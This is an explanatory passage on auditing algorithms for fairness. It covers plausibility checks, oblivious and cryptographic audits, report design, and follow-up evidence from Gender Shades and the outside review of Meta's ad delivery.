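An auditor who has cases with known correct answers can test whether the model's answers are plausible as well as fair. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues count a model as plausible if its error rate on those cases is below some limit. If the answers show equal selection rates but their error rate is above the limit, they may not be the answers customers get.

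The auditor has to keep the labelled cases secret. The paper proves that a check against prior knowledge gives no protection if the provider knows it too, so the auditor can't rely on a public dataset. The check is also useless if the correct answers show no gap between groups, because fair answers are then plausible whether or not they came from the deployed model.

It works best on easy tasks. If competent models get 3% to 4% of cases wrong on one task and 10% to 20% on another, five extra percentage points of error would stand out on the first but could go unnoticed on the second. In the paper's experiments on detecting whether a celebrity was smiling in a photograph, the gap that could escape detection shrank to zero with more audit cases. In those on predicting employment from census data, some of the gap could still escape detection with 5,000 cases.

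### Why flexible models limit clever querying

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, ask what an audit guarantees if the provider later switches to another model of the same type that agrees with every answer the auditor received. If the type is simple, a few well-chosen queries can rule out most alternatives, as with the lender that used a single income cut-off. But if the type is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, an answer about one person reveals nothing about anyone else. Only the number of people audited in each group then matters, and the gap could still lie anywhere within a range of

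2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

The maximum of 2 is the full range, from 100 points in favour of one group to 100 points in favour of the other. An auditor who queries a tenth of each group leaves a range of 1.8, no matter which people they choose. In tests on income and student data, flexible models based on decision trees came close to 2 after the auditor queried a tenth of the records. The effect was much weaker in the COMPAS data.

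This worst case concerns what the provider might deploy later. A random sample still gives a good estimate of the gap at the time of the audit. But for a flexible model, an auditor who wants the result to stay valid would do better to get the model version frozen than to design cleverer queries.

### Hiding the sample

The 2026 paper on oblivious audits hides from the provider which cases count:

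1. The auditor and the provider agree on a long list of candidate cases.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor reads the answers for a random sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries someone has read.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks any sampled cases for which it already knows the answer customers get.

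The provider can't tailor its answers to the sample, and the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit. Each retrieval from a one-gigabyte database takes about a tenth of a second. But the candidate list has to resemble the people the model serves, and the procedure doesn't prove that the committed answers came from the deployed model, so catching a dishonest provider still depends on the cases with known answers.

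Godinot and colleagues simulated a provider that understated its gap, with 50 such cases available. For race in the COMPAS data, the chance of detection rose from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90%. For language in a set of tweets, where the smallest group made up 8% of the cases, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. The improvement assumes a cautious provider. The simulated provider couldn't see the sample, so it left itself a margin and misreported about twice as large a share of its answers, which made it easier to catch than a less cautious one would be.

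### Checking the provider's own figures

An auditor can also let the provider run the evaluation and check a small part of it. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how few checks are enough. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 1 point takes about 9,600 evaluations. The provider can instead evaluate the whole sample and hand over the answers. If the rate calculated from them is wrong by 1 point, at least 1% of the answers must be wrong, so checking 300 answers at random has a 95% chance of finding an error.

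This protocol is most useful when each evaluation needs an expert, such as a doctor reading a scan. The auditor still has to collect the full sample of real cases, and the paper proves that no procedure can avoid this in general. Honest disagreement between experts also weakens the check. If the auditor's and the provider's experts disagree on 2% of cases, the protocol can only distinguish a true claim from a false one when the two differ by more than 4 percentage points. The model must also stay the same throughout.

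### Proving that one model gave every answer

Cryptography can let an auditor check that answers come from a single model without seeing the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that binds it to one model but discloses nothing about that model. The provider then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly with the committed model and reveals nothing else.

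*FairProof* (2024) uses both tools to show that the same model serves everyone and to certify how fairly it treats people similar to each customer. *OATH* (2024) reports that this took about four minutes per answer for a tiny network with 130 parameters. *FairZK* (2025) proves a fairness score for a whole model, which took 343 seconds for one with 47 million parameters. But a proof about a model doesn't show that customers get their answers from it.

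OATH connects the audited model to the deployed one. The provider commits to a model and proves that it is fair on a calibration dataset. Each customer then gets an answer and gives the auditor a commitment to the query, so nobody can alter the record. Later the provider proves, for a random sample of these queries, that the committed model gave the recorded answers, and that the fairness gap across the customers' queries was within the limit. Customers wait about a quarter of a second, and the later proofs take under ten seconds per query for a model with 42.5 million parameters. The number of queries to verify hardly grows as the service gets more customers.

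This requires the provider to run the protocol, customers' software to take part in it, and every query to include a protected attribute. Decisions made outside the protocol remain unverified. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe such methods as intrusive and not yet adopted, so for now most auditors will have to rely on comparisons with real decisions.

### Writing the report

The report should let a reader work out exactly what the verdict covers. The entries for an audit of the warehouse jobs described earlier might look like this.

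| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Women's selection rate at the first screening was at least 0.8 times men's |
| Unit and period | Warehouse jobs at one employer, January to June |
| Version | 4.2, with the same hash and cut-off at the start and end |
| Access | The employer's decision records; no queries |
| Sample | 1,000 women and 1,000 men, chosen at random by the auditor |
| Result and uncertainty | 45% and 50% selected; impact ratio 0.90, 95% interval 0.82 to 0.99 |
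| Consistency check | All 60 records compared with applicants' letters matched |
| Untested conditions | Other jobs, error rates, later versions |
| Funding | The employer, which paid in full before seeing the results |
| Right to edit | The provider could remove trade secrets but not change the findings |

These entries support the claim that version 4.2 met the 0.8 standard for warehouse applicants at this employer from January to June, but not that the tool is fair, or even that it meets the four-fifths rule.

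If an entry changes, the verdict should change too. If the interval ran from 0.75 to 1.08, the verdict would be "not enough evidence". Without the hash or the letters, the auditor could describe only the records the employer supplied. If the evidence came from matched pairs, the auditor could report that a woman's name lowered the score, but not how many women lost an interview. If the provider could veto findings, the auditor should disclose that next to the verdict, because readers can't know what is missing.

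The outside review of Meta's advertising system shows how an auditor's funding and access can limit its findings. In 2022, Meta settled a US government case over discrimination in the delivery of housing advertisements and agreed to have an outside reviewer check its compliance. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Guidehouse received totals for each advertisement from Meta and recalculated the compliance figures. It had no access to internal data and ran no test advertisements. Such a review can establish whether Meta's reported figures meet the targets, but it can do little to establish whether those figures are accurate.

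Other auditors also need enough detail to repeat the test. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tried to repeat earlier audits, but one code repository was missing and parts of another study's database had to be reconstructed from its code. Because publishing everything conflicts with the need to keep labelled cases secret, an auditor can publish the code, the dates and the cases already used, and hold back fresh cases for the next audit.

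### Whether audits change products

The best-known evidence comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

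This is good evidence, though not proof, that publicity led to improvements. The first audit didn't choose its targets at random, and there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos to show whether they were improving too.

The improvements may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's gaps between groups were smallest in gender classification, the task on which both had faced public audits. Companies may therefore fix what an audit measured and leave similar faults elsewhere, so auditors have reason to change tasks and groups between audits.

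Sometimes a company withdraws the model instead. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Twitter stopped using an algorithm that cropped most image previews after outside researchers and its own staff found it favoured white faces. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, found that academic audits generally bring the most visible changes when they name the company publicly and reach the press, activists and regulators. But many prominent academic audits are collaborations with large technology companies and rarely call for wider change.

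The longest record of follow-up concerns Meta. A 2019 settlement with housing groups required changes to its advertising tools, but a later outside audit found that bias persisted in the replacement tool, Special Ad Audiences. The Justice Department says that under the 2022 settlement, Meta stopped using that tool for housing advertisements and built a new system to reduce disparities. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

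The new system compares the people who see an advertisement with those who could have seen it. If the eligible audience is half women but women account for 60% of the views, the variance is 10 points. Meta had to keep the variance by sex below 10 points for 91.7% of advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by estimated race below 10 points for 81% of them. Imana and colleagues point out that these targets are based on views instead of people, so showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women can improve the figures. The targets also give an advertisement with a thousand views the same weight as one with a million.

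They then ran the same real advertisements with and without the system. The variance fell, but each advertisement reached fewer people for the same money, so Meta had in effect passed the cost of compliance to advertisers. The researchers also tested splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. They used only tools available to any advertiser, and found a cost that the official review could not have detected because Guidehouse received no data on costs.
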